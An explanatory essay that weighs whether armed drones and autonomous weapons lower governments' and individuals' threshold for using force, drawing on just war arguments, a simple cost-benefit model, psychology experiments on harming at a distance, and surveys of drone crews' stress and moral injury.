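# Does Delegating Lethal Decisions to Machines Lower the Threshold for Using Force?

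## The claim and how it could be tested

Armed drones, which have no crew on board, let a state kill people in another country without sending anyone within range of return fire. Autonomous weapons, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. Critics of both predict that if killing exposes the killer to less danger, people and governments will do it for weaker reasons. The usual shorthand is that these weapons "lower the threshold" for using force. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years but settled little. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a round of United Nations talks in November 2026 ended with a promise of further talks and no decision on whether future measures would bind states legally.

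"The threshold for using force" can refer to three different thresholds. The person firing the weapon has a threshold for killing. A government has one for initiation, the first decision to use force in a dispute, and another for escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict already under way. These thresholds can change independently. A drone pilot who has watched a man for days may hesitate longer than a bomber crew would, while the pilot's government orders strikes it would never have ordered from a crewed aircraft. A government might also start fights more readily with drones and then be more willing to let them end if, as the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has proposed, states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Evidence about one threshold is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the others.

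### Who decides what

In January 2020 two missiles killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani on a road near Baghdad airport. *Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) recounts that President Trump authorised the strike and the remote operators of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone launched the missiles. The aircraft had no one aboard, but people picked the target and decided to fire, so this was remote control and not the delegation of a decision to a machine.

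A targeting support system changes where the suggestion to kill comes from. Software proposes targets, and a person approves or rejects each one. The attacker's distance from the target can stay the same, since the weapon used may be a drone, a crewed jet or artillery. An autonomous weapon both selects the target and carries out the attack. Only in this case do people delegate the decision about whom or what to strike, and not merely its execution.

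Engineers and lawyers often describe human control over weapons in terms of a "loop". Christof Heyns, a law professor who was then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, used this scheme in a 2013 report. A remotely flown drone has a human "in the loop", a supervised system has a human "on the loop" who can override it, and a fully autonomous weapon leaves the human "out of the loop". Heyns doubted that the middle category would hold up in practice, because a supervisor who has to overrule decisions made in nanoseconds, on data the supervisor may not be able to see, is effectively out of the loop. He also described a "wider loop" in which people still set the goals and decide whether to switch the weapon on. An autonomous weapon in this sense chooses targets but does not decide whether a country goes to war.

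The boundaries of autonomy are disputed, however. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a fixed area as autonomous, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself while it is on. It does so even though a commander can turn the gun off, which sounds like supervision. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee, Tom Watts says the confusion arises partly because those who define the terms have a stake in where the line falls.

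### Where the claim comes from

The idea is much older than the technology. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must consent to a war will think hard before they do, because they will have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage afterwards. A ruler who owns the state as property can declare war almost as an amusement, since his banquets and hunting go on as before. On this argument, consent restrains war only while the people who give it are also the people who suffer. If a weapon spares them the suffering, their consent is still required, but they no longer have that reason to refuse.

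As early as 1998, the UN Secretary-General warned in a report, later quoted by Heyns, that autonomous vehicles might let nations wage war "without the constraint of their people's response to loss of human life". In a 2011 doctrine note, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*, planners at the UK Ministry of Defence asked whether removing the risk of loss would make armed force more attractive to decision-makers, and whether leaders would then turn to war far sooner. They pointed to Pakistan and Yemen, where they said unmanned aircraft had carried out all the American strikes although capable crewed aircraft were available, and thought it "unlikely a similar scale of force would be used" without drones. In Yemen, however, the United States had also fired cruise missiles in December 2009. In the same paragraph, the planners added that every commander has a duty to reduce loss of life,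 and that nobody objects to bomb disposal robots. The ministry has since withdrawn and replaced the note, but a similar view appears in its later planning. Drone Wars UK's *Drones do 'lower threshold for use of lethal force' academic study finds* quotes a ministry paper looking ahead to 2035, in which planners expected fewer casualties to lower both the political risk of a military response and the public's reluctance to support one.

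*The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012), a New York Times essay by the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, describes this worry using a term from economics. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks, or to act more often, when someone else bears the consequences, as when a driver grows careless once insured. The essay opens with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who began to do wrong when a ring made him invisible and he no longer faced consequences. Kaag and Kreps also argue that an accurate weapon may make policymakers lax about first deciding who should be a target, because words like "terrorist" and "contingent threat" stay vague however exact the missile is.

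Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who commanded forces in Afghanistan, is probably the person most often quoted in support of the claim, but his statements were more guarded than others make them sound. In a BBC interview that Just Security transcribed as *General Stanley McChrystal Discusses the Downsides of Drones*, he called drones very effective and said that their use should increase. He saw a danger "if it lowers the threshold for taking operations because it feels easy". Late in 2015 he told a London conference that confidence in drones could make them more palatable to military decision-makers. According to the news report *RAF base may be legitimate target for Isis, says ex-Nato commander*, he feared a widening idea of what counts as a war zone and a persistent state of low-level violence. This is an informed opinion about how drones could lower the threshold, but he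 did not compare decisions taken with drones and without them.

The fullest statement of the argument is in Heyns's report to the United Nations. He wrote that law is only one restraint on force. Others are part of human nature, chiefly people's aversion to getting killed, losing loved ones and having to kill. He thought autonomous weapons could weaken all of these restraints on the side that deploys them. Commanders might then send machines more readily than soldiers. The public might lose interest and leave war to the state as a financial and diplomatic matter. Armed conflict could eventually become normal and no longer be a last resort.

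### A model of the decision

A small model shows which steps the argument needs. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a leader attacks if

pV > M + wL + R

where p is the chance of success and V is the value the leader places on the aim, so that pV is the expected benefit. On the cost side, M is money, L is the number of deaths the leader expects among the country's own forces, w is the political price of each death, and R is the expected cost of retaliation. Casualty aversion, the reluctance of voters and leaders to accept deaths on their own side, is what makes w large.

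Let V = 100, M = 10, w = 5 and R = 15. A crewed mission with an even chance of success and ten expected deaths has a benefit of 50 and a cost of 10 + 50 + 15 = 75, so the leader holds back. A drone with the same chance of success reduces L to zero and the cost to 25, so the leader attacks. A drone with a one-in-five chance of success has the same cost but a benefit of only 20, so the leader holds back. The threshold is the total cost divided by p, and the leader uses force only for aims whose value exceeds it.

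| Mission | p | L | Benefit | Cost | Attack? | Threshold for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 75 | No | 150 |
| Drone, equally effective | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | Yes | 50 |
| Drone, less effective | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 25 | No | 125 |

In the bottom row, the poor drone is not used for an aim worth 100, but it still lowers the threshold from 150 to 125. Someone who only counted attacks would miss this change unless an aim worth between 125 and 150 came up.

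The result also depends heavily on what the drone replaces. If the crewed mission could expect one death instead of ten, its cost in the model would be 30, and the leader would order it with or without a drone. This is a problem for the claim because Reapers have been useful mainly where the airspace is largely uncontested, as Enemark notes, and a jet pilot is fairly safe there too. The critics' case is stronger where the realistic alternative is a ground raid. If w is zero, as for Kant's hunting monarch, removing the crew brings the leader no political benefit. The model therefore predicts the largest effect in countries whose voters punish leaders for losses.

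Autonomy's effect on the inequality is less clear than the debate suggests. A remotely flown drone already brings L to zero, so letting the machine choose the target cannot lower it further. Autonomy might reduce M, since one operator could oversee several aircraft, or raise p, because the weapon could carry on after losing its radio link. It might also remove something the model leaves out, a person's reluctance to kill. Of the aversions Heyns listed, remote control removes the attacking side's fear of death and bereavement, but an operator still has to fire, and only delegation could relieve that person of the decision. A finding that drones make governments readier to strike would therefore not show whether autonomous weapons make them readier still.

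The inequality also has no term for the people being attacked. Their deaths count only to the extent that they provoke retaliation or otherwise harm the leader. Sparing pilots' lives is a real benefit, but the harm from a strike that would not otherwise have happened falls on somebody else, which is moral hazard in the strict sense.

### The duty to protect one's own soldiers

Defenders of drones can accept the whole model and still deny that anything is wrong. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser built the best-known defence on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Under this principle, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concludes that if a strike is justified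 and a drone can carry it out as justly as a pilot could, using the drone is obligatory. He also argues that drones are nothing new in kind. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) cites his description of them as the latest step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Body armour and cruise missiles also protect soldiers, and few people want to give them up for the sake of a higher threshold for using force. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller extend a version of this defence to autonomous weapons, which they consider permissible if they redistribute risk fairly.

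The philosopher Toby Ord takes the comparison further than Strawser does and draws a different lesson. In *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (2014), he accepts that technologies that reduce the harm to a side's own people in war probably lead to more war. He then observes that this also applies to ambulances and blood transfusion. He thinks the argument is good, but that people apply it only to technologies they already find sinister.

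Ord also finds gaps in it. Fewer deaths per war is a benefit, and could outweigh the harm of additional wars. Suppose drones cut a country's own deaths per war by 40 per cent and it fights 20 per cent more wars as a result. Its total losses fall by 28 per cent. If each war is as deadly as before for everyone else, their losses rise by 20 per cent, and whether the world is better off depends on how large those losses were to begin with. Some wars also ought to happen, and a lower threshold would make them more likely. Ord's example is an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda. And the advantage may be temporary, since rivals acquire the weapon too. In the model above, the effective drone is no longer worth using once R rises from 15 to 40.

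So a lower threshold is bad only if it leads to unjustified uses of force. If the threshold falls from 150 to 50, the leader becomes willing to attack for aims that fall between those two values, and the moral question is which of those aims justify force.

Critics answer that they never objected to keeping soldiers safe. David Cortright, replying to two defenders of drones in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), said they had misread him on this point. His concern was the decision to use force at all, which just war theory presumes against and treats separately from conduct once a war is under way. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, likewise dismissed complaints about distance, since snipers and Tomahawk missiles also kill from afar. In *Take Two Drones and Call Me in the Morning* (2012), Brooks worried instead that drones lower or disguise the costs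 of force and so keep leaders from seeing its long-term consequences. Heyns, in his preface to *The Humanitarian Impact of Drones* (2017), a volume by Acheson, Bolton and colleagues, also conceded that in a single case it is hard to find a difference of principle between a missile fired from an F-16 and the same missile fired from a drone. He thought the harm lay in the accumulated practice of states that always have the option of a remote strike.

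The disagreement is about what a drone strike replaces. Strawser compares a drone with a pilot on the same justified mission, and in that comparison the drone is clearly the better choice. Heyns told the United Nations that this is often the wrong comparison, because where a ground invasion lacks support, the true alternative to the machine "may be not to use force at all". Olsthoorn adds that drones may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would, but still more than restraint would. Strawser's principle allows for this objection. It does not require a safer means that would "make the world worse", as drones would if they tempted leaders into enough unjustified strikes. Both sides therefore need evidence of how often drones add to the use of force and how often they substitute for it, which argument alone cannot settle.

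### What would count as evidence

A count of drone strikes cannot show whether the threshold has fallen. If every drone sortie replaced a crewed one, there could be thousands of strikes without any change in the threshold. Ord says the relevant measure is the elasticity of going to war with respect to its cost, which is the percentage change in the number of wars divided by the percentage change in cost. If deaths were the only cost, and a 40 per cent cut in deaths led to 20 per cent more wars, the elasticity would have a magnitude of 0.5. Nobody had measured it when Ord wrote, and he suggested asking economists.

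The claim about governments would be supported if officers or voters approved more strikes when researchers lowered the risk to the crew but kept the aim and the chance of success the same. It would also be supported if states that acquired armed drones then began more disputes than similar states without them, or if archives showed leaders rejecting a crewed operation as too dangerous and then ordering the same attack by drone. It would count against the claim if crewed strikes fell by about as many as drone strikes rose, or if approval depended on the chance of success but not on the danger to the crew.

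In the ministry's example of Pakistan, drones carried out the strikes while jets sat idle, which is what a lowered threshold would look like. But a Predator could stay on a mission for 24 hours, and a fighter pilot cannot circle a village for a day waiting for one man to come out. Washington may have chosen drones because they worked better, which would be a difference in p rather than L. That would still lower the threshold, but any equally effective weapon would have done the same, with or without a pilot. Causation could also run the other way, since a government already set on striking has good reason to buy drones.

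Comparing a remotely flown weapon with an autonomous one on the same mission would help show what delegation adds, because neither puts a crew at risk. Comparing an autonomous weapon with a crewed jet would mix the effect of keeping a crew out of danger with the effect of handing over the decision. The individual's threshold is the easiest to isolate, since a psychologist can vary distance and keep everything else constant, but no experimenter can ask a volunteer to kill anyone.

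## Laboratory experiments on harming at a distance

To get around that obstacle, psychologists deceive volunteers into believing that they are giving a stranger electric shocks or grinding up insects, and vary how far away the victim is. These experiments test the threshold of the person who does the harm. They have little bearing on a government's threshold, because a president who orders an air strike is equally far from the victims whether or not the aircraft has a pilot.

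Distance might weaken restraint because the attacker sees and hears less of the victim. It might also matter that the attacker does less physically, for example flicking a switch rather than driving in a knife. Attackers may also feel less strongly that they caused an injury when machinery or other people come between their act and the injury. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, whom *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes, thought it difficult to hurt a person we touch, easier to hurt one we only see at a distance, easier still to hurt one we only hear, and quite easy to hurt one we neither see nor hear.

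The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own standards. They may give the harm a milder name, hold whoever ordered it responsible, ignore the consequences or think of the victims as less than human. Distance makes consequences easier to ignore, but the other methods can work just as well face to face. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, used a bug-killing task to study dehumanisation, and noted that earlier research linking it to violence left it unclear whether one causes the other. One objection to Bandura, published as a reply in The Psychologist, a British magazine, is that drone crews fit the theory badly, because they are far from their victims but see them in close-up.

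### Grossman's resistance to killing

Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that most people have an intense resistance to killing other humans. He thought this resistance was strongest in hand-to-hand combat and weakest among artillery and bomber crews, who never see their victims' faces.

Much of his historical evidence for the resistance came from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall wrote that fewer than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. He said he had learned this from group interviews with soldiers soon after the fighting. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers tracked down Frank Brennan, an officer who had escorted Marshall to similar interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered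 that Marshall asked open questions and wrote a few cryptic notes on a steno pad, and that firing came up only incidentally. Chambers concluded that Marshall's figure was probably a guess.

The historian Robert Engen then studied Canadian troops, who had fought the same enemy with similar equipment. According to Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie*, he read 161 questionnaires that infantry officers had completed within weeks of leaving combat. No officer complained that his men fired too little, and too much firing seemed to be the more common worry. This is better evidence than Marshall's, although an officer might not notice a man who fired but aimed to miss. In *Killing for their Country*, Engen (2012) goes further and finds little support in biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance to killing.

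The dispute over Marshall's figure has limited bearing on the effect of distance. Even if the figure were right, it would show only that riflemen held back. Finding out whether they would have held back less from farther away requires comparing behavior at different distances.

### Milgram's proximity series

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to punish a "learner" for wrong answers with electric shocks that rose to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Milgram counted volunteers as obedient if they continued to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

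| Where the learner was | Obeyed to the end | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, banging on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Same room, teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

In Milgram's pilot runs, participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and virtually all of them continued to the highest shock level, according to The Psychologist. Milgram added the learner's banging on the wall because he couldn't study disobedience when almost everyone obeyed.

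Obedience fell by more than half as the learner came closer. Most of the drop came when the learner moved into the teacher's room. Hearing cries through the wall instead of banging made almost no difference. The last drop, from 16 to 12, could easily be due to chance with so few people.

The series has other weaknesses. Milgram ran the versions at different times and did not assign people to them at random. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often departed from the published script and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. Gibson (2019) points out in *From Proximity to Argumentation* that the learner's answers came from a tape in many versions. A learner sitting beside the teacher presumably had to perform live, so distance may not have been the only difference between versions.

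A Polish experiment dealt with the timing problem. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth switch, labelled 150 volts. SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* reports that 57 of 80 participants obeyed throughout when the learner was in the room, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. This effect of proximity is smaller than the one Milgram found, but it still appeared in a much better designed experiment. Obedience was highest when the experimenter sat with the participant and the learner was behind a wall, an arrangement much like that of a soldier who fires remotely with a commander close by.

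Two less famous versions of Milgram's experiment are at least as relevant to weapons. In one, the volunteer only read out the questions while another person, secretly an actor, gave the shocks. The learner was no farther away than in the version with cries, but 37 of 40 volunteers continued to the end, compared with 25 in that version. Having someone else give the shocks raised obedience more than putting the learner behind a wall had. In the other, the learner was again out of sight in the next room, but volunteers could choose the voltage, and only one of 40 went to the maximum. Distance seems to have made it easier for people to follow a cruel order, but it did not make them cruel without one.

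### The ladybug experiments

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested whether distance also increases killing that nobody ordered. In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), he and his colleagues told students they were testing a machine that could help make dye or biological samples. A conveyor belt carried ladybugs into a grinder. Rutchick chose ladybugs "because everyone likes ladybugs", according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017).

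The 317 participants each had ten ladybugs in clear plastic capsules. They had to kill at least two with a grinding machine, supposedly to give it a fair test, and could then stop whenever they liked. The grinder was fake and no insect died. One group sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from another room, where they saw and heard it by video link. The researchers told some of them that it was nearby in California and the rest that it was in Virginia.

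Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than students who operated it remotely. However, Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that students who believed the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was close by. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

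Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with one remote group instead of two. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) began with 219 students. Four withdrew before the killing started and ten more did not believe that the insects were dying, which left 205. Including the compulsory two, students beside the machine killed an average of 6.37 ladybugs and remote students killed 6.96.

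That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The averages lay 0.18 standard deviations apart (d = 0.18, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.46). If scores follow a bell curve, a remote student picked at random would kill more than a nearby one about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if distance had no effect. The team had planned for an effect of 0.40. If the true effect is 0.18, a study would need nearly a thousand participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The replication therefore suggests that any effect on behaviour is small, but it does not refute the original result.

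The groups differed more clearly in their feelings than in how many insects they killed. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, remote students averaged 5.06 and nearby students 5.91 (d = 0.42). In 2017 there had been a significant difference in killing and none in emotion. Katz and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which remoteness reduces bad feelings and milder feelings lead to more killing. In this model, the effect of remoteness through feelings accounted for about 0.6 extra insects, roughly the whole gap between the groups. But the students rated their feelings after they had finished, and someone who has just ground up ten ladybugs has a reason to report not minding much. Katz and colleagues accept that the order of cause and effect is unclear.

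### Distance, force and sight

The California and Virginia groups come closest to a clean test of distance in these experiments. Both had the same picture and sound, and only the machine's believed location differed, by thousands of kilometres. Killing barely differed between the groups. The comparison between the same room and the video link is less clean, because a student beside the machine gets more detail than a screen provides. Neither Milgram nor Doliński and Grzyb separated distance from visibility, since a learner who moved into the room also came into view. The Virginia result is also limited, because being told that a machine is far away may not make it feel far away.

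Research on sacrificial dilemmas has produced similar results. In these thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills one. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was acceptable to save the five by dropping a man from a footbridge onto the track. About 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand and 33 per cent of pushing him with a pole. When a switch opened a trapdoor under him, approval rose to 59 per cent if the person at the switch stood beside him and 63 per cent if that person was far away. Distance barely affected approval, but personal force, which Greene's team defined as force that comes from the attacker's own muscles and acts directly on the victim, lowered it. Personal force had this effect only when the victim's death was a means to the goal and not a side effect.

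KMUW (2013), a Kansas radio station, published a commentary that took the study as a warning about drones, since killing by machine can seem less wrong than killing by hand. Personal force can explain why a bayonet feels worse than a missile, but not why a drone would be easier to use than an F-16, because rifle bullets and bombs from crewed jets don't get their force from the soldier's muscles either.

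Greene's respondents were also judging imaginary killings. Bostyn (2018) gave students what they believed was a real choice between letting five mice receive a painful shock and directing it at one mouse instead. The students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they chose.

Distance alone also has little effect on people's sense of a duty to help. It usually coincides with other factors, such as less direct information or less power to make a difference. *Deconfounding distance effects* (2013), by the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann, separated distance from these factors in five experiments and found that it had no effect on moral intuitions. Their separate paper *On having very long arms* found that people far from an emergency seemed more obliged to help if their equipment was near the victims. If the same holds for harm, which they did not test, a drone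 overhead might make its distant operator seem somewhat closer, morally, to the people below.

Other researchers have kept distance constant and changed what people see. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes experiments in which participants divided money with a partner whose face was either clear or blurred. They kept more when the face was blurred. Keeping more money is very different from violence, but the result suggests that what people see can affect how they treat others even when distance stays the same.

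A virtual shooting task came closer to combat. In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) had 30 people respond to computer-generated soldiers seen either from about two metres away or from high above. Half were told to shoot the soldiers and half only to detect them. Reaction times and errors were the same from both viewpoints. Brain recordings suggested lower arousal from above, but only among the shooters, which Petras and colleagues read as weaker moral engagement. However, only the shooters heard gunfire and watched bodies fall, so the difference in arousal may simply reflect a more exciting game at close range. They were also ordered to shoot every soldier, so they had no opportunity to show restraint.

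### From volunteers to soldiers

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out that killing an insect is irreversible, unlike giving a non-lethal shock. In that respect, killing insects is a better model of war than Milgram's shocks. But students sitting right beside the grinder killed more than six of their ten ladybugs, so they showed little restraint that distance could weaken. People are usually far more reluctant to kill a human being, so a slight blunting of feeling would change the decision only for someone already close to firing.

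Soldiers also have training, rules of engagement and reasons to fight, which the students lacked. Training may already have reduced soldiers' reluctance to harm, in which case distance would have a smaller effect on them. Or distance and training might reinforce each other. Neither Milgram nor Rutchick tested soldiers, so their results do not show which is the case.

Laboratories have imitated orders better than any other part of military life, and orders can change how an act feels even without distance. *Obedience and control* (Brigaglia, 2026) reviews research in which Emilie Caspar, Patrick Haggard and colleagues had volunteers give one another real shocks for small sums of money. Volunteers perceived a longer delay between pressing the key and its result when an experimenter ordered the shock than when they chose freely. Psychologists treat that as a sign of feeling less in control of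 the outcome. A soldier at close quarters can have this experience as easily as a drone operator.

If seeing the victim matters more than distance, remote weapons should differ in their effects. A gunner who shells a map reference resembles Milgram's pilot volunteers, who neither saw nor heard the learner and almost all gave the maximum shock. A drone operator with a sharp video feed is closer to the students on the video link, who killed only slightly more than those in the room.

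## The psychology of drone crews

Video might bring operators closer to the people they kill, or it might make killing look like a game. In 2010 Philip Alston, Christof Heyns's predecessor at the United Nations, called for a halt to the CIA's drone strikes and warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). His main concern was legal. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), he objected that policies of targeted killing had blurred and expanded the legal limits on force.

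The PlayStation charge is that drone crews feel little about the people they kill and therefore kill more readily. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on what crews feel, but very little on whether detachment makes them readier to kill. Most of the evidence comes from American and British air force crews, who may differ from the people who carried out strikes for the CIA.

### A shift at the controls

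A Reaper's pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser, and a mission intelligence coordinator works with them. Crews spend most of their time watching, and months or even years can pass between strikes. The Psychologist published an account by a researcher who joined British Reaper crews in 2016 and sat in on a ten-hour mission over Iraq. The next day, the researcher stood behind a crew during two strikes, which killed one person and then six, and found the work remarkably intimate, both visually and emotionally.

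Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo (2015), an American officer who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers, describes how a drone crew carries out a strike. Once the crew has approval, the pilot moves the aircraft into position, chooses a weapon and releases it. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if the weapon needs it, guides it with a laser. Both watch the impact on their screens.

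After a strike, the aircraft often stays overhead for hours so that the crew can assess the damage. This is probably the biggest difference between drone crews and jet pilots, who seldom see the aftermath. Jet pilots also rely on screens. Mary Cummings, a former F-18 pilot quoted in Scientific American, said she "saw everything through cameras and TV screens".

Soldiers abroad live with their unit, but drone crews go home to their families after a shift, and those on rotating shifts have little time for colleagues. In Campo's interviews, crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after a mission were over three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) includes testimony from a sensor operator nicknamed Simmo who, eighteen hours after returning from a trip, was back at work watching a prisoner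 being beheaded, unable to stop it.

### Post-traumatic stress and long hours

If drone crews experienced killing as a game, it should rarely cause them psychological harm. Wayne Chappelle of the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine led the main surveys of these crews. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues asked Predator and Reaper crews to rate 17 symptoms, such as disturbing memories and trouble sleeping, from 1 to 5. Of the 1,084 participants, 47 (4.3 per cent) reported symptoms that matched the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). This rate is at the low end of the estimates for troops returning from the battlefield, which range from 4 to 18 per cent.

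An earlier Air Force survey of 670 operators had put 5 per cent at high risk, counting those whose total score reached 50 out of 85. By that measure, the rate in the later survey was only 1.6 per cent. Chappelle's team thought the Air Force might have helped by placing psychologists with security clearances inside drone units, although differences in method could also explain the drop.

Only 49 per cent of the crews responded to the later survey. If non-respondents had PTSD symptoms at twice the rate of respondents, the overall rate would be about 6.5 per cent. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) later found a rate of 6.15 per cent among 715 people who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a study of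 US Army drone operators that found a higher rate, 8.2 per cent within 24 months.

Medical records give a far lower number. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber searched the records of 709 Air Force drone pilots from 2003 to 2011 and found three new diagnoses of PTSD (Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, 2013).

| Source | Who | What the researchers counted | Rate |
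|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Air Force survey | 670 drone operators | Symptom score of 50 or more | 5% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 drone operators | Symptom score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 drone operators | Symptoms matching PTSD criteria | 4.3% |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2019 | 715 operators who had seen a traumatic event | Symptoms matching PTSD criteria | 6.15% |
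| Otto and Webber | 709 drone pilots | New PTSD diagnosis in medical records | 0.4% |

Pilots had a strong reason to avoid a mental health diagnosis because the Air Force grounded anyone who received one. A pilot typically had to go six months to a year without symptoms or medication before applying to fly again. Anonymous surveys avoid that problem, but a high survey score is not a diagnosis, and the surveys also covered sensor operators and intelligence coordinators.

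It is less clear whether drone pilots fare worse than other pilots. Otto and Webber compared their 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. About 8.2 per cent of the drone pilots and 6.0 per cent of the others had at least one new mental-health diagnosis or counselling record. After they adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems, the overall rate was 1.1 times as high among drone pilots (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is not a clear difference.

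However, most of the drone pilots had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. Only 82 had flown only drones and never deployed, which was too few to analyse separately. The comparison is therefore mostly between pilots who moved to drones and pilots who did not. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites a survey that did find a gap, in which 5 per cent of 670 drone pilots were at high risk of PTSD, compared with 1 per cent of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. But Chappelle's team call the 670 "drone operators", a term they also use for sensor operators and intelligence coordinators. The group may therefore include people who were not pilots, and some of the gap may come from differences in their jobs rather than in the aircraft.

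Much of the strain on drone crews has little to do with killing. Otto and Webber cite a survey in which 15.3 per cent of 600 Predator and Reaper crew members described themselves as highly stressed and 19.5 per cent as emotionally exhausted. Among 264 people who worked on the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, the figures were 19.4 and 33.0 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a survey in which crews' stress came more often from long, erratic schedules than from exposure to combat. Of the intelligence coordinators, who do not fire weapons, 39 per cent reported high stress, compared with 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots. In Chappelle's 2014 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to have symptoms matching PTSD. But longer hours also mean more time spent watching violence, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

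### Guilt without danger

Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It does not require fear for one's own life, so it seems a more likely injury than classic PTSD for someone who kills from a base in Nevada. The Air Force surveys did not measure it directly.

In the 2019 survey, operators were more likely to have PTSD symptoms the more often they had seen enemy forces kill civilians or had felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. Campo found something similar when he interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed. About 28 per cent reported negative emotions after a first strike, compared with 73 per cent for strikes that killed or nearly killed someone unintended. He had few such strikes to analyse, but the difference was statistically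 significant.

These findings make it hard to believe that crews see only shapes on a screen. They also show that people who did not pull a trigger can feel guilt. Blair, a Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, distinguish between living through something and watching a person you care about go through it. Simmo watched the death of a prisoner he had not harmed and could not have saved from his seat.

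### What crews say about it

Writers often reduce drone crews to two types, which *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes as courageously restrained heroes and "gung-ho joystick warriors". Some of the material in Campo's interviews fits each type, but much of it fits neither.

All 111 people told the researcher that flying a drone in combat was not like playing a video game, and many resented the question. They played games for an average of 2.4 hours a week, about as much as other Western adults, by the researcher's comparison. One said of the people on the screen that "their kids look like my kids". Another felt more connected to the fighting than an F-16 pilot would be, because "I watch body parts get gathered. I watch funerals." One person in Lee's collection had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper. He was surprised that his body reacted the same way each time,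 with a dry mouth and a sick stomach.

Other statements support Alston. About one in six of Campo's interviewees sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from combat, and one wanted to feel that way because it helped prevent remorse. Someone else said the work had felt like a video game until a deployment made it real. One person wanted to kill more. But 13 of the 14 people who described themselves as disconnected reported some psychological reaction to their first strike.

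E-International Relations' *Drones and Video Games* suggests instead that operators compare their work to games to make sense of an unfamiliar experience, and that this does not make them callous. It quotes a drone pilot, Major Martin, who found a strike surreal and almost like the computer game Civilization, "except with real consequences".

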